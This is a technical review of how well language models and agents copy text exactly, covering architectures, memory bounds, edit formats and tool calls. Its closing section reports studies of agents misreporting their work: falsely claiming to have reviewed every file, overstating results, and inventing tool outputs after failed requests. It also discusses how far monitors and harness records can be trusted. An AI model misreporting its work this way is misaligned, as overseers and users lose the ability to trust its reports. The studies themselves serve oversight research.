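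More reasoning doesn't always improve accuracy. In SyntaxBench, DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote an average of 1,555 reasoning tokens for each pair of short strings and gave the right edit distance 37.5% of the time. Turning reasoning on lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy on palindromes from 95% to 89%. Gemma 4 31B scored almost the same with reasoning on or off, but the benchmark recorded no reasoning tokens for it, so the setting may have had no effect.

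If reasoning again took three times as many tokens as the document, checking a copy of a 30,000-token contract would require about 90,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues note that a simple program can solve their tasks in time proportional to the length of the text. Larni and colleagues recommend ordinary library functions for edit distance.

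## Do state-space and hybrid models copy less well?

State-space models carry a fixed-size memory from one token to the next instead of looking back at every earlier token. They usually copy long text less accurately than transformers, although newer designs can learn to copy thousands of tokens with special training. Hybrid models add a few attention layers, which largely restore the ability to find a passage. At least one hybrid family still fails on long runs of a single letter.

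A fixed memory is attractive because it takes up less space when the text is long. A transformer stores keys and values for every token, so its memory use grows with the text. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, calculate that a common type of attention layer needs 128 megabytes for a text of about 33,000 tokens. A fixed-memory layer in their model needs about one megabyte for a text of any length.

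### Updating a fixed-size memory

At every token, a state-space model updates its memory h and computes an output y:

hₜ = A hₜ₋₁ + B xₜ

yₜ = C hₜ + D xₜ

Here xₜ is the vector of the current token. A determines how much of the old memory remains, B determines how the token enters it, and C determines what the model reads from it. D passes the token straight to the output. In Mamba, a widely studied state-space model, A, B and C depend on the current token, so the model can learn to keep some tokens in memory and let others fade.

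Linear attention is a close relative that makes it easier to see how stored tokens interfere. It uses queries, keys and values like ordinary attention but drops the softmax, which allows it to add everything into one table of numbers, S:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜ vₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜᵀ qₜ

Reading with a query returns the sum of all stored values, each multiplied by the dot product of its key with the query. If the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, reading with one of them returns exactly its value. But at most 128 keys with 128 entries can be at right angles to each other, so when a text stores more keys than that, some reads return a mix of values.

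DeltaNet reduces this mixing with the delta rule. Before it stores a value, it reads what the memory already returns for the new key, then writes only the difference between the two. Suppose the memory holds v₁ under k₁, the next pair is v₂ under k₂, and the two keys have a dot product of 0.6.

| Read with | Linear attention returns | Delta rule returns |
|---|---|---|
| k₁, the older key | v₁ + 0.6 v₂ | 0.64 v₁ + 0.6 v₂ |
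| k₂, the newer key | 0.6 v₁ + v₂ | v₂ |

The delta rule gets the newer value exactly right but makes the older one less accurate. Two later designs also let the memory fade, as Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tasklets*. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole memory by a factor below 1 at each step, and Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) uses a separate factor for each channel of the keys.

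### How much random text fits

Once the source has ended, the model has only its memory of it. Under greedy decoding, the same memory always leads to the same output, so the model can copy at most as many different strings as its memory has states. Jelassi and colleagues turned this into a bound. On random strings of L symbols from an alphabet of D, a model with b bits of memory fails with a probability of at least

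1 − 2ᵇ / Dᴸ

A random letter carries about 4.7 bits, so 300 of them carry about 1,410. A model with 1,409 bits of memory must fail to copy more than half of such strings, and one with 1,400 bits must fail on more than 99.9%. More parameters or a better update rule can't change this. The same memory could still be enough for repetitive text, because a run of 300 b's fits in 14 bits, five for the letter and nine for the count.

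Bhattamishra and colleagues proved a related limit for a task in which the model reads a text, then a position, and must output the symbol at that position. A recurrent model needs at least as many bits of memory as the text has symbols, whereas a one-layer transformer can do the task with a width that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The limit on equality tests in the previous section comes from the same kind of argument.

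These limits are loose in practice because real models have large memories. Jelassi and colleagues note that even a memory of 1,000 numbers, each 32 bits, could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A single fixed-memory layer in Olmo Hybrid has about 550,000 numbers.

But a model with enough memory to hold a text still has to learn to store it and read it back in order. When Jelassi and colleagues trained models to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than Mamba. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, didn't learn the task at all. Mamba's early collapse in their test on longer strings, described above, also suggests that learning was the problem.

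### Pythia and Mamba

In 2024, Jelassi and colleagues also compared pretrained Pythia transformers and Mamba models, which had 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and were trained on the same collection of text. The prompt contained a passage of web text twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to complete the third copy. Even the smallest Pythia model copied far better than the largest Mamba model, although the Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

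Shuffling the words made both families worse at copying, but Mamba declined more, and the largest Mamba model copied none of the shuffled 300-token strings. Natural text is easier to compress than shuffled text, so a fixed memory can hold more of it.

The phone-book test was closer to everyday use. The models received a list of invented names and numbers, with lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777", and had to give the number for one name. With 70 or more entries, the smallest Pythia model again beat the largest Mamba model.

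Fixed-memory models do much better at lookup when the search target comes before the text. In the lookup test described earlier, the run of letters to continue came after the string, and Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the run came first, they handled longer strings perfectly and beat the transformers that used ALiBi or no position encoding. They could search for the run while processing the string and ignore the rest. This order wouldn't help with copying a whole document, since the model needs all of it.

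### What newer designs can store

Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how much text newer memories can hold. They trained single-layer models to copy random tokens and found that the models copied about one token correctly for every 30 numbers in the memory. At 16 bits per number, that is 480 bits per token, although a random token from their vocabulary of 4,096 carries only 12 bits. The theoretical bound therefore allows about 40 times as much text as these models could copy. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) similarly found that recall in a simplified Mamba depends on the memory size multiplied by the number of layers.

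The table shows results for larger single-layer models on copying 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Each model's memory held 131,072 numbers. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave the models the correct preceding tokens at each step and scored each token separately.

| Design | Correct tokens |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | 91.4% |
| DeltaNet | 90.4% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 88.0% |
| Linear attention, one fading factor per head | 83.7% |
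| Linear attention, one fading factor per channel | 66.8% |
| KDA | 48.5% |

KDA did worst because 44% of its key channels lost half their content within one token, which left it with much less usable memory. DeltaNet was more accurate on the last eighth of the source (92.9%) than on the first (87.6%), as the example with two keys suggests.

In Tasklets, a smaller but stricter test, Zuhri and colleagues trained 24 architectures to copy 128 tokens forward, backward or with distracting tokens left out, and scored them on exact match. Transformers and several designs with the delta rule did better than state-space models such as Mamba. Memory size doesn't explain the delta-rule models' advantage over Mamba, since none of them had a larger total memory. The delta rule may not fully explain it either. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's more closely matched comparison, plain linear attention did as well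 as DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule. All the delta-rule models in Tasklets also had short convolutions (small filters that combine neighboring tokens), which several other designs lacked.

### What ordinary training teaches

Lindqvist and Orvieto also pretrained language models of about 340 million parameters on web text, with a context of 4,096 tokens. Given a source of 2,048 tokens, the transformer predicted 95.4% of the copy correctly and DeltaNet predicted 56%. With a source of 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet's score was close to the 50% it reached without a source, so it was hardly using it. The transformer fell to 33% at that length because the copy extended past its training context.

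Further training on copying raised DeltaNet's score to 99.8% at 4,096 tokens without changing the size of its memory. The transformer reached 100% but fell to 3% at 8,192 tokens, whereas DeltaNet still scored 62% at 16,384.

Even 99.8% accuracy per token is too low for reliable exact copying, since a 4,096-token copy would contain about eight errors. If the errors were independent, only about 3 copies in 10,000 would be perfect. The training also reduced DeltaNet's accuracy at predicting text without a source from 49.4% to 22.4%.

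Ordinary text gives a model little practice at copying. In the web text, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. Lindqvist and Orvieto therefore repeated some sentences later in the training text and gave extra weight to tokens that were easier to predict with more context. A KDA model trained this way throughout scored 48.9% on extracting facts from documents, compared with 21.0% after standard training and 52.1% for a standard transformer. It was only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

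The same model still had trouble producing complete answers. In tests with a number or code hidden in a long text, it predicted 98.1% of the answer's tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. When it had to write the whole answer itself, it got 65.8% of answers exactly right, though that average includes one additional kind of hidden text.

### Hybrid models now in use

Many developers add attention layers rather than rely on a fixed memory alone. Qwen3.5 has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. Kimi Linear has 20 KDA layers and seven attention layers, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). The Granite 4.0 models that Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) study in *Who Asks, Who Answers* use attention in only four of their 40 layers.

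*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) explains that the architecture keeps attention because a fixed-size memory can hardly reproduce exactly the direct retrieval of tokens that attention provides. The team's hybrid model beat a full-attention model on eight of nine benchmarks, but none of the nine tested copying.

Late in pretraining, the Qwen Team also replaces full attention with sparse attention, which covers only the blocks of text that a smaller component ranks highest. An attention layer can then miss the token it needs if that token's block ranks low.

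Merrill and colleagues made a more controlled comparison at 7 billion parameters. They built Olmo Hybrid to match the transformer Olmo 3 as closely as possible and tested both on RULER, a collection of long-context tasks. The last row shows a version without position encoding in its attention layers.

| Model | 4K tokens | 16K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
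| Olmo Hybrid, no position encoding | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The transformer, Olmo 3, did better on short texts and the hybrid did better on long ones. However, three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only the last 4,096 tokens. The test therefore compares two ways of supplementing a few full-attention layers, not a hybrid with a transformer that uses full attention in every layer.

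Leaving out position encoding may cause other problems. The Qwen Team found that a hybrid without it did about as well in pretraining as one with it, but was much more likely to keep writing endlessly after later training. This matters because exact copying includes stopping at the right point, and RULER scores wouldn't necessarily show the problem.

### How few attention heads are enough?

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, disabled attention heads in three hybrid models, Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma. The models had to find a sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of irrelevant text. Without any attention, all three scored zero, even when the prompt contained the text and the question twice. Keeping about 15% of the heads was enough for nearly perfect retrieval.

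Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, needed even fewer. They disabled each attention head of Llama-3.2-1B in turn and measured how much worse the model got at looking up values in a list. They kept the most important heads, replaced the others with state-space components, and trained the resulting hybrid to imitate the original model.

| Attention heads kept | Looking up values in a list | Extracting facts from web pages |
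|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 66.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 72.5% |
| All 512 (original model) | 99.3% | 78.6% |

Ten heads, or 2% of the total, recovered most of the lost performance. The list column probably overstates how well the method works, because Bick and colleagues chose the heads using the same kind of task. A gap of more than seven points remained on web pages. Neither study tested copying of long passages.

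Michalak and Abreu conclude that the state-space layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but Zeng and colleagues found that such layers are essential to it. They gave hybrids a dictionary of eight entries, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. The intact models were right at least 99% of the time. Removing the first three fixed-memory layers from Qwen3.5-9B lowered its accuracy to 1%, even with every attention layer still in place.

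Zeng and colleagues then ran Qwen3.5-9B on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions. They took the output of one group of fixed-memory layers at the last token of the first prompt and inserted it at the same place in the second. In 97% to 99% of cases, the model answered the first prompt's question. The fixed-memory layers had determined which dictionary entry was needed, and the next attention layer retrieved it.

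### Reading the source with tools

A model can also keep the source outside its memory and read it piece by piece. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) proved that a model with fixed memory must eventually fail on tasks where the number of likely outputs keeps growing with the size of the task, such as copying random strings. Longer reasoning doesn't help, and neither does a single tool call, because the model has to hold whatever the tool returns. With repeated tool calls and suitable training examples, a fixed-memory model can learn any such task that a computer program can solve, and can generalize to any length.

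In the arithmetic experiments, the tool let the model create pointers into the text, move them one token left or right, and read the token there. With this tool, a Mamba model trained on additions of up to five digits added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. For other tasks, the table shows the largest problem size at which each model scored at least 5%.

| Task | Largest size in training | Mamba | Pythia |
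|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 | 79% at 20 |
| Multiplying by a two-digit number | 10 digits | 100% at 1,000 | 12% at 14 |
| Evaluating a network of logical operations | 10 nodes | 98% at 1,000 | 5% at 1,000 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks | 49% at 12 | 100% at 8 |

Malach and colleagues didn't test plain copying, but the same tool would let a model copy in a loop, as a program does, by reading a token, writing it and moving the pointer. The pointer would keep the model's place even in a run of identical letters. But the models had trained on step-by-step demonstrations of each method, so the results don't show that a state-space model would find such a loop by itself.

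The researchers also trained Mamba and Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters to fix a bug in programs of up to 16 files. Pythia did better on small programs. On larger ones, Mamba did better if it had learned to edit a few files at a time and run the code in between, but it failed if it had learned to print every file first and then write all the changes.

### Finding the right token among repeats

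Attention gives a model access to every token in its context, but the model still has to select the right one. Selecting it was a large part of the difficulty for RecurrentGemma-2B, which scored 50.3% at finding the hidden sentence. When Michalak and Abreu blocked attention to everything except that sentence while the model wrote its answer, the score rose to 85.7%.

Repeated text makes the choice even harder. In the tests by Guo and colleagues described earlier, Qwen3.5, a hybrid model, had trouble with long runs of one letter but not with random letters.

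A hybrid could in principle copy better than a transformer. Its fixed-size memory could count the tokens copied so far, and an attention layer could use that count to find the next token by position. Zeng and colleagues found that the memory can determine what attention looks up, but Qwen3.5's failures suggest that ordinary training doesn't produce a reliable counter.

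## What goes wrong when agents copy identifiers, code and documents?

In practice, exact copying is usually one step in a larger task. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal by calling tools, such as a file editor or a payment service. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it inputs and runs its tool calls. To fix a bug, an agent may have to copy a file path into one call and several lines of old code into the next.

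The harm from a copying error depends largely on whether anything detects it. If an agent miscopies a file path, the tool usually finds no such file and returns an error, so the agent can try again. If the agent drops a digit from a table while rewriting a report, the file saves normally and the work continues. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, calls the second case a silent failure, because the action takes effect incorrectly without raising an error.

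### Copying numbers into code

Programs often contain long lists of constants, such as calibration values or cryptographic test data. The January 2026 benchmark *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* provides a test protocol and scores for copying such lists into code. Eleven open models received lists of decimal numbers with about 28 digits each and had to write Python code that assigned each number to its own variable. A run was perfect if every number appeared in the code digit for digit.

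| Numbers in the list | Perfect runs, in two batches | Average share of numbers copied | Same share for gpt-oss-120b, the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% and 39% | 63.5% | 100% |
| 300 | 0% and 0% | 15.7% | 73.9% |
| 500 | 0% and 0% | 7.1% | 35.9% |

With 2,200 runs at each length, the zeros are not due to chance. But some of the failures may not be copying errors. The best run on 500 numbers stopped at 271, which could be due to a limit on output length, but the benchmark has no record of output lengths to check this against. In more than half of the runs on 500 numbers, the code contained none of the numbers.

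The check is also lenient in one way, since it ignores order and duplicates. Code that adds the same number twice could pass.

An incomplete list usually doesn't trigger an error message. If one of 500 numbers is missing, Python adds up the other 499, and nothing about the total shows that it is wrong. The benchmark covers only older open models, so it is a poor guide to how often the leading models of late 2026 make such copying errors.

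### Documents after twenty edits

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of document editing in 52 professional fields. It uses real documents, such as recipes, subtitles and accounting ledgers, and pairs each edit with an instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger.

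Each test consists of ten such round trips, or 20 interactions. In the main experiment, the model has no tools and writes out the edited files in full, so it has to copy everything the edit doesn't change.

A program for each field scores how much of the original content remains. It compares meaning rather than characters, so 0.2 kg of butter matches 200 g. The table shows six of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
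|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

Similarity scores fell by an average of 25% for the three best models and about 50% across all 19. These drops don't measure the share of words altered. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% after 20 interactions.

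In every model, at least 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops of ten points or more in a single round trip, while many other round trips left the document almost intact. If miscopied tokens were accumulating steadily, one would expect a more gradual decline.

The benchmark can't cleanly separate copying errors from editing errors, because it scores the document only after the model has made an edit and reversed it. An extra experiment suggests that editing causes most of the loss. A model normally cycles through five to ten different edits. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 repeat a single edit and its reversal ten times, it scored 87.1% at the end, compared with 66.9% for varied edits on the same documents. It rewrote the document equally often in both cases, so copying errors should have done similar damage. However, a model that repeats one edit may settle on a version of the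 document it can easily reproduce.

Another breakdown counts the parts of each document, such as the ingredients in a recipe. Missing parts accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss in the two weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but 22% to 27% in Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. In the Claude models, most of the loss came from parts that were present but wrong, which are harder to notice. Neither category measures copying errors alone, since a wrong amount could come from a miscopied digit or a bad currency conversion.

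Four GPT models had final scores about six points lower on average when they were given tools for reading files, writing files and running code. The models often typed out the new files instead of using a program to change them. Even GPT 5.4, which ran code most often, did so for only 45% of its edits. *DocOps* (2026) describes a related problem in office files, where agents complete a local edit but damage formulas, styles or headings elsewhere.

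*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, 2026) describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and notes that commercial systems can add checks that its simple harness lacked. Newer models probably also lose less content. Within the GPT family, the final score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% between models released 16 months apart.

### Identifiers in tool calls

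A model has to copy a customer number or file path exactly, while it can paraphrase a sentence and keep its meaning. Small models can miscopy such strings, as they did with the random keys described earlier. Error rates for hashes, file paths and other identifiers in agents' real tool calls are much harder to find, because studies mostly count broader kinds of mistakes.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examined developers' reports of agent bugs and found 11 cases in which a model used a nonexistent tool or argument, or got the name of a real one wrong. Willison (2026) discusses a developer's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, unlike older Claude models, sometimes add invented fields to edit requests in a harness called Pi. The edit itself is usually correct, but Pi rejects the request and prompts the model to try again. The developer suspects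 that Anthropic trained the newer models heavily on the edit tool of its own harness, Claude Code.

Errors in copying long random identifiers rarely go unnoticed. If a model gets one character of a 40-character hash wrong, the result almost certainly matches nothing, so the call fails. But when account numbers are issued in sequence, a number with one wrong digit may belong to another customer.

An agent can also invent an identifier when it should reuse an old one. Some services ignore a repeated request if it carries the same identifier as the first, which prevents a customer from paying twice. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents whose code failed after some of its actions had already taken effect. The agent's recovery did harm in 30 cases, and in two thirds of these the agent repeated an action.

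In a pilot of 17 cases with one model, letting the model supply identifiers brought no detectable improvement, because the model created a new identifier for the same action. The harness could instead compute the identifier from the content of the request. This would have recognized every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. But in another 30 cases it would have matched actions that the task required, as might happen if a customer wants two identical orders.

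### Edits that begin with a quotation

Most coding agents change a file by replacing one piece of text with another. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) found that independently developed agents had converged on this method. The model writes out the old and new text, and the harness searches the file for the old text and replaces it. The instructions quoted in *ChainSWE* (2026) require the old text to match the file exactly, including spaces and indentation, and to occur only once.

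An edit can therefore fail even when the model quotes the old text perfectly. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested the format with old text derived from the correct edits, which ruled out copying errors. Replacement still failed in 11 of 97 cases, all because the old text occurred in several places. Quoting more of the surrounding lines fixes this but gives the model more text to copy.

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4,000 runs of two coding agents with four models. Some edits failed because the text to be replaced was missing from the file or occurred more than once. The harness reports such errors, but the agent doesn't always recover. One agent using Devstral-Small tried and failed 183 times to replace text in the same file, until it reached its cost limit.

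Failure rates vary widely by model and format. In *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, _can1357 (2026) tested 16 models on small bugs in the code of React, a software library. With the patch format OpenAI designed for its own models, 50.7% of Grok 4's patches and 46.2% of GLM-4.7's failed. Grok Code Fast 1 completed 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with short line tags, a method explained below.

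nwyin, in *Hashline vs Replace*, tried to reproduce the advantage of line tags with three models and three programming languages. The table shows the share of tasks completed. Each figure comes from only 20 tasks, so a difference of five points is a single task.

| Model | How the model marks the old text | Python | TypeScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | quotation | 95% | 80% | 95% |
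| Gemini 3 Flash | line tags | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | quotation | 90% | 85% | 85% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | line tags | 85% | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | quotation | 65% | 75% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | line tags | 50% | 70% | 55% |

Line tags did worse in Python and made little consistent difference in the other two languages. The choice of model mattered more than the format.

In the runs with quotation, 20 of 134 edits failed. In about 11 of these, the model had invented the old text. In about eight, it had included the line numbers that the harness displays beside the code. Only one failure came from a stray space. Many harnesses are nonetheless designed to handle near misses. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) tries nine ways of matching the old text, from exact to very loose. In this small sample, looser matching would have fixed at most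 one of the failed edits.

Rejected edits may slow agents down more than they reduce final success. When *CODESTRUCT* (2026) removed a tool that edits code by its structure, agents had to edit by quoting text. GPT-5-mini's costs rose by 38.7%, but its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) found that capable models most often failed by making the wrong change in the right place, which better copying would not prevent.

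### Which edits fail silently?

A harness that locates edits by quoted text can reject an edit when the text isn't there, whereas one that uses line numbers can change the wrong line without raising an error if the intended line has moved.

Althoubi measured this difference with 640 prepared edits to 224 Python files. Before applying an edit, he changed the file's indentation or shifted its lines, as another edit might do after the agent has read the file. The table shows the results for single-part edits.

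| How the edit finds its place | Correct change | Wrong change without an error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Approximate quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Patch with surrounding lines | 37.5% to 53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

In the remaining cases, the harness rejected the edit and left the file unchanged. Finding a function by name failed silently in 12.7% of cases even when the file hadn't changed, because several functions shared a name.

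Approximate matching allows many edits to succeed that would otherwise fail, but it can also apply an edit in the wrong place. For edits with several parts, its rate of silent errors rose to 39%. Althoubi reduced such errors to one in 8,320 trials by rejecting weak or ambiguous matches. But this method applied only 51% of single-part edits correctly, compared with 98% for approximate matching.

The edits were prepared rather than written by a model, so these results show what happens when a location is out of date, but not how often locations go out of date in practice.

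### From pointer networks to line tags

Pointing to text instead of writing it out is an older idea. In 2015, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly introduced pointer networks, whose output is a position in the input rather than a word from a vocabulary. Gu and colleagues adapted the idea to copying words in 2016. In 2017, See, Liu and Manning combined pointing with ordinary writing in a system for summarizing news. It gives a word w the probability

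P(w) = g × P_vocab(w) + (1 − g) × (total attention on w in the source)

where P_vocab is the usual probability from the vocabulary and g is the learned weight on writing instead of copying. If g is 0.2 and a rare surname gets 0.9 of the attention, the surname has a probability of at least 0.72, even if it isn't in the vocabulary.

Transformers can copy unfamiliar words, but they have to find the right place in the source text for every word. Agents can now specify a range of lines or a whole file once, and ordinary software copies the characters.

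To edit by line number, an agent first requests the file with numbered lines, then gives the numbers of the first and last lines to replace and the new text. The harness makes the change. The model doesn't have to quote the old code, but it must choose the right range, write the new code correctly and use current line numbers. The editing tool in *Reinforcement Building* (2026) prints the changed region afterward, so the agent has a chance to notice mistakes.

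Line numbers can be difficult for smaller models. In *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B separately on several formats and averaged its success across five sets of programming tasks.

| Format | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Rewriting all the code | 57.1% |
| Line numbers, changed lines only | 14.1% |
| The same, with line numbers shown in the source | 31.1% |
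| Quotation, as little as possible | 45.7% |
| Quotation, at least three surrounding lines | 54.4% |
| Rewriting whole functions | 57.3% |

Copying more text gave better results here. Cheng and colleagues suggest that complete functions are easier for a model to write than fragments, because they resemble the code it trained on.

A line tag combines a line's number with a hash, a short code computed from the line's content. The harness shows these tags when the agent reads a file. In an example from _can1357, line 3 contains only a closing brace and has the tag 3:0e. To change that line, the model gives the tag and the new text. The harness recomputes the hash and rejects the edit if the hash no longer matches.

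The model still has to choose the right line and copy a few characters. The check can also miss a change. A two-digit hash like the one in the example has 256 possible values, so a different line matches by chance about once in 256 times. An identical line always matches, so if line 3 moves down and another closing brace takes its place, the old tag is still valid and the edit can go to the wrong brace.

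### References and copy programs

A harness can also spare the model from copying a tool's long output by saving it to a file and giving the model a short name to pass to the next tool. The content stays intact, but the model still has to choose the right file and version. Short names can make mistakes harder to detect, because a model that writes "result 4" instead of "result 3" may still be naming a real file.

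If the model needs information from the file, it also has to find the right passage. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents used a chemistry simulator whose reports run up to 846,800 characters. Some agents received the whole report in the tool's answer, and others received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. The two groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents with the table of contents reported it as their answer less often.

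The harness or server can sometimes supply a value without involving the model. In *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026), agents had to repeat a setting from an earlier step when they checked the status of a job. If they left it out, the tool used a default and often contacted the wrong service. The agent could notice the resulting "not found" error, but the message hid the real cause. Once the server stored the setting, such errors fell from 198 to zero across three models. The agents omitted the setting rather than miscopying it, but storing it prevents both mistakes.

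The most reliable way for an agent to copy a whole file is to run a program that copies every byte from the source to the destination. To use a long list of constants, the agent can write code that reads them from a file, so the numbers never pass through the model's output. The agent still has to give the right paths and select the right part of the source. A mistake in the program can affect thousands of entries, but a person can check a few lines of code more easily than thousands of numbers.

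The command also has to reach the program unchanged. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 47,828 shell commands from real sessions with Claude Code. Of the commands that contained code, special characters or long text, Claude Code's command-line tool altered 12.0% before they ran. All ten harnesses in the study altered some commands, so a wrong string in a tool call can come from the harness rather than the model.

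Programs can compare files just as exactly. The agent gives two paths, and the program reports the first difference or finds none. The agent has to choose the right files and decide whether differences such as spacing matter. If it gives the same path twice by mistake, the program will correctly find no difference, and the agent may conclude that an altered contract is unchanged.

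## What do logs and monitoring lose when a model's quotations may be wrong?

Most people who supervise agents read a record afterward instead of watching every step, and how far they can trust that record depends on what wrote it. A harness can save every tool call and result exactly, while a model that writes a log, summary or report can leave things out or get them wrong. A second model that monitors the first by quoting from its transcript can also misquote. Software can check whether the quoted words occur in the transcript, but not whether the monitor chose the right passage or found every passage that matters.

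### What a harness record can prove

A harness's record of tool calls and their results is exact because no model has to retype them. An agent's report proves only that the agent wrote it, not that it quotes those calls and results correctly.

| Question | Harness record | Agent's report |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent run the tests? | Contains the command and the time | Contains the agent's statement that it did |
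| What did the tests output? | Contains the output itself | Contains the agent's copy or summary |
| Did the agent open a file? | Shows whether text from the file reached the agent | Contains the agent's statement that it did |
| Did the agent take that text into account? | Usually doesn't show this | May include an explanation, which can be wrong |

A harness record can also be incomplete or misleading. Harnesses sometimes alter a command before running it, as the previous section explained, so a complete record needs both the model's request and the command that ran. A tool's output can also be wrong, for example if a mail service confirms a message it never delivers.

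Even an exact record is misleading if the software that analyzes it misses something. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 559 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' real sessions with coding agents. The records came in four incompatible formats. Some agents edited files through shell commands, so the edited file's name appeared only in the command text. If the researchers had not searched there, they would have counted no documentation activity for one family of agents.

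### How agents misreport their work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used harness records to check agents' reports. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a billing service's code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to describe the scope of their review. All the files fit in the models' context windows. The researchers counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file appeared in a tool result.

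By this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either wrongly reported a full review or didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5, for example, opened every file in 39 of 100 runs and falsely reported a full review in 36. Agents that made this false claim missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

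Some agents delegated part of the reading to other agents, and the harnesses stored the helpers' activity separately. Smyth and colleagues had to add those records before counting, or they would have wrongly reported that some agents skipped files their helpers had read.

Misreporting is also common in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the preceding records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. In a separate set of cases, users had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the problem:

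- An agent created four to-do files and reported that the number pending had risen from 6 to 14. The directory listing contained ten. The wrong count had also gone into a file that tracked the state of the project.
- An agent reported "All clean" after running a code checker. It had filtered the checker's output down to a line about how many files the tool had checked and fixed, which didn't establish that there were no errors. A later check found one.
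- An agent reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it belonged to the previous version.

Few of these problems are copying errors, so an agent that copied every tool result perfectly would still have most of them. Of the 339 admitted claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, while 3.2% misreported numbers, 3.8% misreported actions and 6.2% misreported check results.

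Agents also sometimes report tool results that never existed. In an *AgentDecept* (2026) test, GLM 5.3 FlashX invented tool outputs and return numbers while handling an Amazon return, after its requests had failed. The benchmark puts agents under pressure, so it doesn't show how often this happens in normal use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected user-reported failures, and in 10.3% of them the agent had misreported its own actions. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise.

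These errors need not be deliberate. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes many false statements by 16 models that ran for dozens to hundreds of hours each, but no case in which a model's reasoning expressed an intention to lie. A harness record can show that a statement is false, whatever caused the error.

### What reports leave out

A report can also mislead by omission. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final messages with 355,942 tool calls from SWE-chat. The messages referred to only about one call in eleven. A model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the final message alone recovered roughly a fifth of the record.

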